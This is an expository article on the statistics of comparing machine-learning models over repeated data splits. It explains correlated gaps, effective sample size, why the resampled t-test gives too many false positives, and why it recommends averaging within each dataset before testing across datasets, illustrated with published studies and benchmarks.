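# Comparing models over repeated train/validation/test splits: averaging the gaps and counting the evidence correctly

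## What is compared when a dataset is split repeatedly

Repeated splitting compares two machine-learning methods on a dataset too small for a single split to give a reliable answer. An analyst randomly divides the examples into a training set and a test set, trains both methods, and records the difference between their test scores. The analyst then pools the examples and repeats the process with a new random split. Fifty rounds yield fifty differences, and their average varies less than any single difference. Most statisticians accept the average but disagree about how much evidence the fifty differences provide, because all fifty come from the same examples. A significance test that treats them as fifty separate experiments will too often give a significant result when the methods are equally good.

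### The three parts of a split

A split is one random division of a dataset, usually into three parts. The analyst fits the model's parameters on the training part and uses the validation part to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. The analyst uses the test part only after those choices are final, to score the model. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) count data used to decide when a neural network stops training as development data, even if the analyst has labeled them a test set.

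Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples is split into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. A model that would be right on 80% of all possible examples will rarely score exactly 80% on the 200 test examples. The random choice of test examples typically moves the score by about 3 points, and by 5.5 points or more in roughly one split out of twenty. A model that is truly 2 points worse than another can therefore score higher on the test set.

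Both a model's score and its rank against another model can change with the patients used to evaluate it. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) used records of 564 patients to predict whose bleeding would return, setting aside 142 for testing. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a recurrence above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is guessing. When they redrew the split twenty times, the score of an ensemble of decision trees ranged from 0.640 to 0.804. They also compared the trees with a plain regression on six variables. Within the training patients, the trees were slightly ahead, 0.713 to 0.699, but on the 142 test patients the regression led 0.766 to 0.688.

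Datasets of this size are common. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) examined the most-used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. Splitting a dataset this small leaves less data for training and little for testing. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls a random split of a small dataset a waste of information.

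### Learning algorithms and trained models

A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns training data into a model, and a trained model is the fixed predictor that comes out of one training set. People confuse the two when they say "logistic regression does well here" but have measured only one fitted regression. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a model once and builds it into the device, so it needs the best trained model. A company that sells an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships the learning algorithm, which then produces a different model for every customer.

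Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the distinction down. Let f be the model that algorithm A produces from n training examples, and let R(f) be its expected loss, or average penalty for error, on a new example. R(f) depends on which training examples A happened to receive. The expected loss of the algorithm itself is the average of R(f) over all the training sets of size n that could have turned up:

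R_n(A) = E[R(f)]

A single trained model gives one draw from the distribution behind that average. It may be a lucky draw.

Eve and colleagues count hyperparameter search (the search for good settings), early stopping and the choice among saved versions of a model as parts of the learning algorithm, so long as all the data they use come from outside the test part. Choosing the version that scores best on the validation part inflates its validation score, but the test score still reflects how much that way of choosing helped or hurt. A fresh split therefore has to repeat the tuning as well as the fitting. Hamou and colleagues deliberately kept the settings from their original training patients in all twenty repeats, to isolate the effect of the division, so the spread they report leaves out whatever tuning would have added. As a result, on average, about 106 of the 142 patients in each new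 test part had already helped to choose the settings, though the harm is probably slight because only three settings were involved.

Dietterich lists four sources of random variation that a comparison of algorithms has to allow for even when tuning is done properly: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the algorithm (such as the starting weights of a neural network), and mislabeled data, which limits the score any algorithm can reach.

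### Three ways to split 1,000 examples

With random splits, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation, the analyst reshuffles all 1,000 examples each time and divides them into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Because each split doesn't depend on the earlier ones, the analyst can run ten, look at the result, and run forty more. But the examples are not tested equally often. After ten splits, about 107 of the 1,000 examples will never have been in a test set, while others will have been in four or five. After fifty splits, an example will have been in a test set ten times on average.

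K-fold cross-validation removes the unevenness by testing every example exactly once. With K = 5, the analyst divides the examples into five folds of 200. Each fold serves as the test part once, while the other 800 examples are used for training and validation. The training parts overlap heavily, but the test parts never do.

Repeated K-fold cross-validation reshuffles the dataset and divides it into K new folds for each repetition. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation give fifty results, the same number as fifty random splits, and every example is in a test set exactly ten times.

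In a constructed example with 120 cases, Baygin and colleagues find that accuracy varies with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.3 points over twenty random splits but only 1.2 points over twenty repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. Most of the difference arises because each random split tests 18 cases, whereas each repetition of cross-validation tests all 120. Their five-fold scheme also keeps class proportions steady across folds, which removes some further variation. The cohort still has only 120 people, and Baygin and colleagues warn against reading the smaller spread as proof that the estimate is closer to the truth.

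In all three schemes, the models learn from 600 examples, so nobody tests how the algorithms perform when trained on all 1,000. Dietterich has to assume that the difference between two algorithms changes only slowly as the training set grows, and nobody can check that assumption directly at the full size.

### The gap, and the statistics that describe it

Both algorithms should run on the same splits. The gap on each split is model A's score minus model B's. Some test parts are harder than others and lower both scores, so the subtraction cancels much of this shared variation.

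How much pairing helps depends on the variance of each model's scores and the correlation between them. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (exactly together). The variance of the gap between A and B is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points from split to split and the models run on unrelated splits, the gap has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If they run on the same splits and their scores correlate at 0.9, it has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing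 for this reason, and recommends matching the other sources of randomness too, so that ten runs use ten splits, with both algorithms trained on each split and given the same seeds where possible.

This correlation, between two algorithms on one split, helps the analyst. A different correlation, between the gaps from two splits of the same dataset, causes trouble. From here on, ρ denotes this second correlation.

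Suppose a laboratory collects five datasets separately and the gaps on them are +3, +1, −1, +2 and 0 points. The mean gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.6. The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically vary if the laboratory collected five new datasets. For independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, which is 0.71 here. A t-test divides the mean by its standard error, giving 1.41, and converts this ratio into a p-value, which is the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero if the true average gap were zero. The p-value here is 0.23, so the laboratory would not report a difference under the usual convention, which requires p to be below 0.05.

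A test's power is how often it detects a difference that exists. Its false positive rate is how often it reports a difference when none exists. Using a threshold of 0.05 is supposed to keep the false positive rate at 5%, but this depends on certain assumptions. The most important one for repeated splits is that the results are independent of one another.

### What counts as one observation

Now suppose the laboratory copies each of the five gaps ten times and runs the same test on the fifty numbers. The mean is still 1, but the standard error drops to 0.20, the ratio rises to 4.95, and the p-value falls below 0.0001. The evidence for a difference now looks very strong, although the copies added no information.

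Researchers often count repeated measurements as if they were new subjects, which is close to copying numbers. This error is called pseudoreplication, and Lazic (2010) illustrates it with height in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. Measuring ten unrelated people provides ten pieces of information about the average height of a population, but measuring one person ten times provides only one.

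Lazic gives a laboratory version of the problem in which ten rats, half of them treated, are each tested on three days. An analyst who counts the thirty results as independent gets a statistically significant p = 0.045, but the same test ratio gives p = 0.069 when the sample size is correctly counted as ten. In one two-group case that Lazic cites, a moderate correlation of 0.30 between measurements within a group raises the false positive rate from 5% to 37%. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

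The first step in counting the evidence correctly is to identify the unit of analysis, which is whatever the test counts as one independent observation. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and claims a sample size of a million, when the sample size is one because there was only one run. Krishnamachari advises finding the level at which the experiment is randomized anew and counting observations at that level.

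With repeated splits, the dataset corresponds to the person and each split to another measurement. A second reading of someone's height adds almost nothing, but a second split adds some information because it tests other examples with models trained on somewhat different data. Baygin and colleagues work through an intermediate case in which 600 short brain recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between recordings of the same person, are worth about 48 independent recordings, which is their effective sample size. Fifty gaps from one dataset also have an effective sample size, which depends on ρ.

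Some machine-learning papers already count each dataset only once in their tests. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) has sixty gaps from six datasets, and its aggregate tests use the mean gap on each dataset. All six means are positive, so a sign test gives p = 0.031, the smallest value it can give with six datasets.

Whether six is the right count depends on what the comparison is meant to establish, and Dietterich's taxonomy allows for three quite different aims:

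- Which of two trained models will make fewer errors on new examples?
- Which of two learning algorithms will, on average, produce the better model from a new training set of the same size and kind?
- Which of two learning algorithms will do better on new datasets?

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) addresses the last of these, where the sample size is the number of datasets, no matter how many times each one is split.

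Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have settled on four main ways of counting repeated splits. The first averages the gaps within each dataset and counts the dataset once. The second keeps every split in the statistical test but widens the standard error to allow for the correlation between gaps. The third changes how the data are split so that at least some of the results are independent. The fourth counts test examples instead of splits.

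## Why gaps from repeated splits are correlated, and what averaging them changes

The gaps from two splits are correlated because the splits reuse the same examples. Suppose we split 1,000 examples at random twice, each time with 800 for training (including validation) and 200 for testing. An example has a 0.8 × 0.8 chance of landing in both training sets, so the two sets share 640 examples on average, or 80% of each. The two test sets share an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 examples, or 20% of each. On average, another 160 examples are used for training in the first split and testing in the second, and 160 for the reverse.

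These counts change little from one pair of splits to the next. The number of shared test examples has a standard deviation of about 5, and it determines the other three. Even if the two test sets shared no examples, the training sets would share 600 of their 800, so any two 80/20 splits have overlapping training sets.

### Three links between two splits

The simplest reason the gaps are correlated is that the test sets share examples. Suppose that, by chance, the dataset contains too many examples of a kind that model A handles well. Those examples appear in many of the test sets, so A scores higher than the other model in most splits. Reshuffling doesn't correct this, because every split draws on the same 1,000 examples.

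The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the two trained models stay the same across splits. Let v be the variance, across examples, of the difference between their scores. A gap averaged over 200 test examples has a variance of v/200. Two gaps with 40 test examples in common have a covariance of 40v/200², or v/1,000. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.2, which equals the fraction of the data used for testing. With a 70/30 split, the correlation would be 0.3.

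The second reason the gaps are correlated is that the training sets share examples. A few odd or mislabeled examples may hurt model B more than model A. Each of them is in about 80% of the training sets, so the same few examples hurt most of the fifty trained versions of B and shift most of the gaps in A's favor.

The third link comes from examples used for training in one split and for testing in the other. Dietterich gives an example with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns each new example the class of the closest training example. The dataset has a large cluster of points from one class and a small cluster from the other, and two-fold cross-validation divides it into halves. If the whole small cluster falls into one half, both runs do badly. The run that tests on that half gets every point in the cluster wrong, because its training half contains no examples of that class. In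 the other run, some points in the small cluster may be the nearest neighbors of test examples from the other class, which are then misclassified. If the small cluster divides evenly between the halves, both runs do well. The errors of the two runs are therefore correlated, even though the runs share no training examples and no test examples.

Dietterich also found this kind of dependence in a real task, recognizing printed letters. Within a ten-fold cross-validation, the gaps on two folds had a statistically significant correlation. Shared test examples cannot explain this correlation, because the folds don't overlap. Gaps from cross-validations on separate datasets showed no such correlation.

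O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, put the three links into one formula by giving every example two influences. The first is its effect on the result when it is in the test part. The second is its effect through the models it helps to train. Their theory concerns the score of one model, but a gap is also an average over test examples, so the same algebra applies to it. Let V be the variance of the test influence from one example to another, T the variance of the training influence, and C the covariance between the two. For random 80/20 splits of 1,000 independent examples, their results give, to a first approximation:

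variance of one gap = V/200 + T/800

covariance of two gaps = (V + T + 2C)/1,000

The correlation ρ is the second line divided by the first. If training has no influence, T and C are zero and ρ is 0.2, as before. If T is half as large as V and C is zero, ρ rises to 0.27. The covariance C is positive when the examples that favor A in the test part also favor A in the training part. With the same T, C = 0.2V raises ρ from 0.27 to 0.34. If the examples that favor A in one role favor B in the other, C is negative, and C = −0.3V lowers ρ from 0.27 to 0.16.

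The training terms fade in large samples when an algorithm minimizes the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, because adding or removing one training example near the minimum hardly changes the expected loss. An example is logistic regression scored by log-loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to what actually happened. O'Connell and Speiser show that the terms can remain when the reported score differs from the minimized loss, and most benchmarks report accuracy or a ranking score.

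A correlation of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable figure for working through the arithmetic of 80/20 splits, but the actual correlation can differ. Eve and colleagues give the test fraction as a standard approximation of the correlation, and in some of their experiments extra splits helped more than that approximation implies.

### The variance of an averaged gap

Suppose each of K gaps has variance σ² and every pair of gaps has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by K to get the mean divides its variance by K²:

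variance of the mean gap = σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

If ρ is 0, the variance of the average gap is σ²/K, as for independent measurements. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however many splits there are, because all the gaps are equal.

The effective sample size is the number of independent gaps whose mean would have the same variance. The mean of m independent gaps has variance σ²/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives:

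effective sample size = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As K grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the limit is 5. Ten splits are equivalent to 3.6 independent results and fifty are equivalent to 4.6, so the last forty splits add about as much information as one independent result. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10 and fifty splits are equivalent to 8.5 independent results. With ρ = 0.5, the limit is 2.

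An independent result here is the gap from a single split of a newly collected dataset of the same size. Fifty splits of one dataset are therefore a little less informative than five datasets of 1,000 examples with one split each. They are still a large improvement on a single split, and they require more computing time but no more data.

### Sampling variance and split noise

The variance formula becomes easier to interpret after some rearranging:

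variance of the mean gap = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

K appears only in the second term. O'Connell and Speiser call the first term sampling variance and the second split noise, and they define both without reference to correlation. Sampling variance is the variance, from one dataset to the next, of the gap averaged over every possible split. Split noise is the variance of the result when the splits are redrawn on a fixed dataset, and that variance is then averaged over the datasets that might have been collected. The two add up exactly to the total variance.

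Two random splits have only their dataset in common, so the covariance between their gaps equals the sampling variance. The correlation ρ is therefore the share of a single gap's variance that comes from having this dataset and not another, and it cannot be negative for random splits.

Suppose single gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ is 0.2. The variance of 4 then consists of 0.8 from the dataset and 3.2 from the split. The mean of ten gaps has a variance of 0.8 + 0.32, and the mean of fifty has a variance of 0.8 + 0.064. The standard errors are therefore 1.06 and 0.93 points, compared with 2 points for a single split. Averaging over every possible split would still leave a standard error of 0.89 points.

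Only more data can reduce that remainder. O'Connell and Speiser prove that sampling variance depends on the sizes of the dataset and the training sets, and is the same for every splitting scheme that trains on the same number of examples. It is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. In this example, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 4,000 examples with the same 80/20 split would lower the floor from 0.89 points to about 0.45.

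Splitting schemes differ in split noise mainly because some use the examples more evenly than others. Over fifty random 80/20 splits, an example appears in a test part ten times on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3. An example that appears in more test parts also appears in fewer training sets. The average gap therefore gives some examples more weight than others, and the weights change whenever the analyst redraws the splits. K-fold cross-validation gives every example the same weight in both training and testing, which removes the largest part of the split noise.

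The difference is considerable when there are few splits. Five random 80/20 splits and one run of five-fold cross-validation both train each algorithm five times on 800 examples. If only shared test examples matter, five random splits give an average gap whose variance is 80% above the minimum set by sampling variance. Fifty random splits bring it within 8% of that minimum, while a single run of five-fold cross-validation reaches it. With real learning algorithms, cross-validation retains some split noise because pairs of examples that land in the same fold can have joint effects. Repeating cross-validation with new folds reduces this remaining noise but not the sampling variance. The small spread that Baygin and colleagues found across repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reflects only the remaining split noise.

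O'Connell and Speiser also dispute the common claim that using more folds raises the variance of cross-validation because the training sets become more alike. Any two training sets do share more examples as the number of folds grows. But each example keeps the same share of the total training, and the covariances that come from training add up, to a first approximation, to the same amount for any number of folds. The overlap between two training sets is therefore a poor guide to the precision of the average.

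### Why the ordinary t-test fails

A t-test estimates the standard error of the mean gap from the spread of the K gaps around their mean. All K gaps come from one dataset. If that dataset happens to favor A by a point, every gap and the mean rise by a point, so the spread does not change. On average, the sample variance of the gaps is σ²(1 − ρ), which is the split noise of a single split.

The t-test then divides this figure by K. The result, (1 − ρ)σ²/K, is the split noise of the average. The sampling variance is missing entirely. Comparing it with the full variance shows that the t-test's standard error is too small by a factor of

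√((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.2, the true standard error is 1.9 times the reported one for ten splits and 3.7 times for fifty. The ratio keeps growing with more splits because the reported standard error shrinks toward zero while the true one approaches a positive limit.

If the gaps follow a normal distribution and the two algorithms are equally good, the t-test's ratio is an ordinary t ratio multiplied by the factor above. With ten splits, the result is significant at the 5% level when the test's ratio exceeds 2.26 in either direction. The ordinary t ratio then needs to exceed only 2.26/1.87 = 1.21, which happens 26% of the time. With fifty splits, it needs to exceed only 0.55, and the false positive rate rises to 59%.

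| Random splits (ρ = 0.2) | Effective sample size | True standard error divided by the t-test's | False positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 26% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 59% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 70% |

Even with a weaker correlation of ρ = 0.05, a quarter of the value in the table, the test has a false positive rate of about 30% at fifty splits.

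For one fixed dataset, this t-test correctly tests whether the average gap over all possible splits is zero. Random splits are independent draws from all the ways of dividing the dataset, so fifty gaps are a fair sample of the gaps it can produce. But on a finite dataset that average is almost never exactly zero, even when the algorithms are equally good in the population, because any sample contains slightly too many examples that suit one of them. With enough splits, the test will detect that small imbalance. It is a mistake to treat the result as a conclusion about how the algorithms compare on new data.

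We can't estimate ρ from the fifty gaps to correct the standard error, because a dataset that favors A shifts all the gaps equally without changing their spread. Using the losses on individual test examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. Eve and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that no formula built from those losses and their squares or products can give an unbiased estimate of the variance in general. Any correction therefore needs either an outside assumption about ρ, which the corrected t-test makes, or a different way of splitting the data.

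### Dietterich's simulation

When Dietterich examined the t-test on random splits in 1998, it was the most popular test in the machine-learning literature. Researchers usually ran thirty splits, with two-thirds of the data for training, and treated the thirty gaps as independent. Dietterich's simulation was the first to show clearly how badly this works.

To guarantee that the simulation's two algorithms were equally good, Dietterich assigned each one a probability of misclassifying each example instead of training it. In the version with an average error rate of 10%, algorithm A had a 5% chance of error on one half of the population and a 15% chance on the other half. Algorithm B had these rates reversed. The two were equally accurate overall, but on any single example one was three times as likely to err as the other.

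Each of 1,000 trials drew a new dataset of 300 examples and split it at random thirty times, with 100 examples in each test part. The simulation randomly determined whether A and B got each test example wrong. Each trial ended with a t-test on the thirty gaps at the 5% level. Since the algorithms were equally good, every significant result was a false positive.

A dataset of 300 will rarely contain exactly 150 examples from each half of the population. If 160 come from the half on which A does better, A's expected error rate on that dataset is 9.7% and B's is 10.3%. All thirty splits draw their test parts from the same 300 examples, so they all measure this accidental advantage. In Dietterich's words, the test can "detect and magnify this difference" until it becomes statistically significant.

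The t-test on random splits had a much higher false positive rate than the other four tests in the comparison, three of which had acceptable rates. Running more splits increased its false positive rate, as the theory predicts. The rate for a t-test on the folds of a single cross-validation did not increase in this way with more folds, because each example is in only one test set.

The simulation is simple enough to check against the formulas above. With an average error rate of 10%, the correlation between two gaps is only 0.018. It is this low because the simulation draws new errors in every split, so a shared test example carries over only its tendency to favor A or B. A trained model would usually repeat its mistakes on the same example. Even this small correlation raises the calculated false positive rate of the 5% test to about 7% for ten splits, 11% for thirty and 24% for a hundred.

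Because the simulation involves no training, it cannot show the effect of overlapping training sets, as Dietterich acknowledges. Dietterich then tested real learning algorithms on realistic data, but left this t-test out because it had performed so poorly and took so much computing time. The 1998 evidence against the t-test therefore shows only the effect of shared test examples. Dietterich concluded from this evidence that the test "should never be employed" and recommended others, including a new one based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation.

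The test is still easy to find in software. *Resampled paired t test*, a documentation page for the Python library mlxtend, shows how to use it to compare logistic regression with a decision tree. The page also warns that the gaps are not independent, because test sets overlap with one another and with training sets.

### A better estimate and a misleading count

Running many splits is still useful. The mean of fifty gaps is a better estimate of the true difference than any single gap, and in the running example its standard error is less than half that of a single gap. The problem arises only when a significance test uses fifty as the sample size, which treats the correlated gaps as independent.

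The true standard error and the one the t-test gives are easy to confuse because both shrink as the number of splits grows. If single gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ = 0.2, going from ten splits to fifty lowers the true standard error from 1.06 to 0.93 points, or by 12%. The t-test's standard error falls from 0.57 to 0.25 points, or by 55%, mostly because the test treats the correlated gaps as independent.

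Suppose the mean of the fifty gaps is 0.6 points. The t-test divides 0.6 by a standard error of 0.25, which gives a ratio of 2.4 and p = 0.02. The true standard error gives a ratio of 0.65, which two equally good algorithms could easily produce. The best estimate of the difference is 0.6 points with either standard error, so an analyst who has to pick one algorithm should still lean toward A. But the data are compatible with B being better by a point.

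Error bars can lead to the same mistake. Many papers report a mean gap plus or minus the standard deviation across splits, or that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of splits. The first measures how much the gap from a single split depends on how the data happened to be divided, and the second measures how precisely we know the average gap over splits of this dataset. Neither includes the sampling variance, so neither shows how much the gap would change with new data.

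Counting errors of this kind also arise without repeated splits. The original plan in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on formulas for grading probability forecasts, was to compare two settings on 90 pairs of results, drawn from combinations of dataset, experimental condition, random seed and model selection rule. But the two selection rules were applied to the same trained run, and the paper estimates that treating all 90 pairs as independent overstated the effective sample size about tenfold. The mean difference was the same under either count, but it was statistically significant with 90 pairs and not significant after related results were grouped.

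## Averaging the gap and counting each dataset once

The simplest remedy is to average the gaps within each dataset and give the statistical test only that average. A dataset with fifty splits then counts as one result, just like a dataset with one split. Supporters of this approach argue that more splits make the measurement on one dataset more precise, but only another dataset adds independent evidence. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, write that "the dataset—not an individual prediction or seed—is the experimental unit."

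The standard form of this approach comes from Demšar's 2006 paper, which recommends comparing two algorithms with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one number per dataset. Twenty years later, Grushina and colleagues still treat this as the standard choice. They average up to five runs of a language model on each of 24 datasets, subtract the score expected from guessing, and run the test on the 24 differences.

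### The procedure

To compare algorithms A and B on D datasets, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Run both algorithms on the same splits of each dataset and record the gap on every split.
2. Average the gaps within each dataset, which leaves D numbers however many splits there were.
3. Test whether those D numbers lie around zero, using a t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Datasets can have different numbers of splits, but both algorithms need a score on every split included in the average. *TabBioMed* (2026), a comparison of 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, accepts a model's cross-validation result only if every fold produced a valid score. Otherwise, a model that crashed on the hardest folds would be scored only on the easier ones.

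*LACS* (Choi, 2026) uses the t-test version to evaluate a method that speeds up training by skipping examples the model already classifies with high confidence. Choi split each of 14 datasets three times, averaged the three results for each dataset, and computed a confidence interval from the 14 average gaps. In the most favorable of six comparisons with training on all the data, the mean error fell from 23.36% to 22.96%. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.08 to 0.72 percentage points, not adjusted for the six comparisons.

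Pairing matters even more across datasets than across splits. In Choi's comparison, error rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points across datasets, because some datasets are much harder than others, but the gaps have a standard deviation of only about half a point. The standard error of the mean gap is therefore 0.15 points. It would be about 4.3 points if we treated the two sets of error rates as unrelated. When a paper reports "23.36 ± 11.46", the 11.46 describes how much the datasets differ in difficulty and has almost no bearing on how precisely the gap is measured.

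Averaging across datasets also requires a common scale. Accuracy gaps are always in percentage points, but errors in predicting house prices and delivery times have different units. Many benchmarks therefore rescale each dataset's scores or replace them with ranks before combining them.

### The signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test uses the direction of each gap and its rank by size, but not the size itself. Suppose an analyst has these average gaps from eight datasets:

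| Dataset | Mean gap (points) | Rank, if A is better | Rank, if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | 7 | |
| 2 | −0.3 | | 1 |
| 3 | +0.9 | 4 | |
| 4 | +3.2 | 8 | |
| 5 | −0.4 | | 2 |
| 6 | +0.6 | 3 | |
| 7 | +1.5 | 6 | |
| 8 | +1.1 | 5 | |
| Sum | | 33 | 3 |

The smallest gap, ignoring its sign, gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank 8. The ranks of the datasets where B is better add up to 3. If the algorithms are equally good and the gaps are distributed symmetrically around zero, each gap is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. Only five patterns give B a rank sum of 3 or less: no negative gaps, a single negative gap at rank 1, 2 or 3, or negative gaps at ranks 1 and 2. Another five give A a rank sum of 3 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/256, or 0.039.

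A t-test on the same eight numbers gives almost the same answer, p = 0.037. The two tests can disagree when one dataset is extreme. If A were better by 32 points on the fourth dataset instead of 3.2, the ranks and the signed-rank p-value would stay the same, but the t-test's p-value would rise to about 0.27. The mean gap would more than quadruple, but the standard deviation would increase by an even larger factor. This makes the signed-rank test the safer default. Its drawback is that it can favor an algorithm that is slightly better on most datasets and much worse on one or two, and those failures may matter a great deal to whoever uses it.

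### Why more datasets help more than more splits

Each dataset has its own true gap, because an algorithm that suits one dataset may not suit another. Let τ² be the variance of the true gap from dataset to dataset. Averaging K splits on each of D independent datasets then gives:

variance of the overall mean = (τ² + σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K)/D

The second term inside the brackets is the variance of an averaged gap on one dataset, as before. Adding splits reduces only part of that term, while adding datasets reduces the whole expression.

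Suppose the standard deviations τ and σ are both 1 point and ρ is 0.2. The table gives the standard error and the power of a t-test on the dataset means for several designs, with power calculated for the case where A is truly better by 1 point on average.

| Datasets | Splits of each | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.46 | 42% |
| 6 | unlimited | 0.45 | 44% |
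| 12 | 1 | 0.41 | 61% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.33 | 80% |

Twelve datasets with one split each are more informative than six datasets with any number of splits. Ten splits per dataset are still better than one, and may be the only improvement available to someone who can't find more datasets.

The analyst doesn't need to know τ, σ or ρ to run the test. The D means vary because the datasets really differ, each dataset is a finite sample, and some split noise remains after averaging. Their sample variance therefore estimates the whole expression in the brackets, and dividing it by D correctly estimates the variance of the overall mean. The main statistical advantage of this approach is that the spread across independent datasets includes the effect of ρ, which the analyst can't estimate from a single dataset.

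Pooling all the splits loses this advantage. With six datasets and ten splits of each, a t-test that treated the sixty gaps as independent would give a standard error of about 0.17 points, when the true one is 0.46. If the algorithms were equally good on average, the difference would still come out significant roughly 45% of the time.

### Sixty gaps reduced to six

*Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (April 2026) evaluates a new classifier for graphs, which are datasets whose examples are linked to one another. It compares the classifier with the strongest competing model on each of six datasets, using ten matched splits per dataset, and averages the sixty resulting gaps into six means, one per dataset. The strongest competitor is the same model on five datasets and a different one on Chameleon, so this comparison is harder to win than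 one against any single competitor.

| Dataset | Mean gap (points) | Splits won, out of 10 | 95% interval from the ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers | +1.87 | 7 | −0.07 to +3.81 |
| Amazon-Photo | +0.39 | 6 | −1.20 to +1.98 |
| Chameleon | +0.92 | 7 | −0.14 to +1.98 |
| Cornell | +2.97 | 7 | −4.05 to +10.00 |
| Texas | +1.99 | 7 | −2.35 to +6.33 |
| Wisconsin | +0.98 | 5 | −3.84 to +5.81 |

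Every interval includes zero, even though the intervals treat the ten splits as independent and are therefore too narrow. No dataset gives convincing evidence on its own, but all six means are positive. If the signs were random, all six would agree in 2 of the 64 possible patterns, so the sign test and the signed-rank test both give a p-value of 0.0313, the smallest either can give with six datasets.

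The t-test on the same six means gives a much smaller value, p = 0.0105, but there is good reason to distrust it. It estimates the standard error of the overall gap from the spread of the six means and gets 0.38 points, whereas the intervals in the table imply that split noise alone should produce about 0.73. The six means happen to lie closer together than such noisy measurements usually would. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin have only 37, 38 and 51 test examples. One example in Cornell's test set is worth 2.7 points, and the gaps on Cornell's ten splits range from −10.8 to +18.9.

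In this case, counting all sixty gaps as independent would give a larger p-value, about 0.036. Averaging within datasets removes a bias in the count, but it doesn't always raise the p-value. With only six averages, the estimate of their spread is unreliable and sometimes too small.

### How TabArena combines its splits

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard for models that learn from tables, using 51 datasets. It repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset with fewer than 2,500 examples, for 30 splits. Results vary less on larger datasets, so it uses three repeats there, for nine splits.

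The seventeen small datasets are a third of the total but account for 510 of the 816 splits. If every split had the same weight, they would have 63% of the influence on the leaderboard, simply because their scores are noisier and need more repetition. Erickson and colleagues instead average each model's error over all the splits of a dataset before combining datasets.

*Thinking in Depth* (2026), which evaluates new models on the same benchmark, uses a slightly different order to compute average ranks. It ranks the models within each split, averages those ranks within each dataset, and then averages across datasets. The order can change which model comes out ahead. For example, a model that narrowly wins 16 of 30 splits and badly loses the other 14 beats its rival if the models are ranked first, but loses if the errors are averaged first. Both methods count each dataset once.

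The main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses between pairs of players into one number per player. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten of every eleven comparisons. The ratings' confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws results at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the ratings. The width of the intervals depends on whether the bootstrap draws whole datasets or single splits. If it draws whole datasets, the intervals reflect how the ratings might change with other datasets. Drawing single splits treats the splits as independent.

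Erickson and colleagues report 100 rounds of bootstrapping but don't say what they resampled. According to *Thinking in Depth*, TabArena's intervals come from 200 rounds that resample datasets. In *TILE*, Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use TabArena's Elo implementation on 100 other datasets with five splits each. They count each split as a contest worth one-fifth of a point and resample whole datasets, so a dataset's five splits stay together. Every split therefore affects the ratings, but the five splits are not treated as independent observations. *TabBioMed* also resamples datasets.

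The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes its intervals as a bootstrap over datasets, but the procedure draws pairs of a dataset and a split. A resample can therefore include one split of a dataset and omit another, as if they were two datasets. The report also averages ranks over all the pairs, so a dataset with more splits has more weight.

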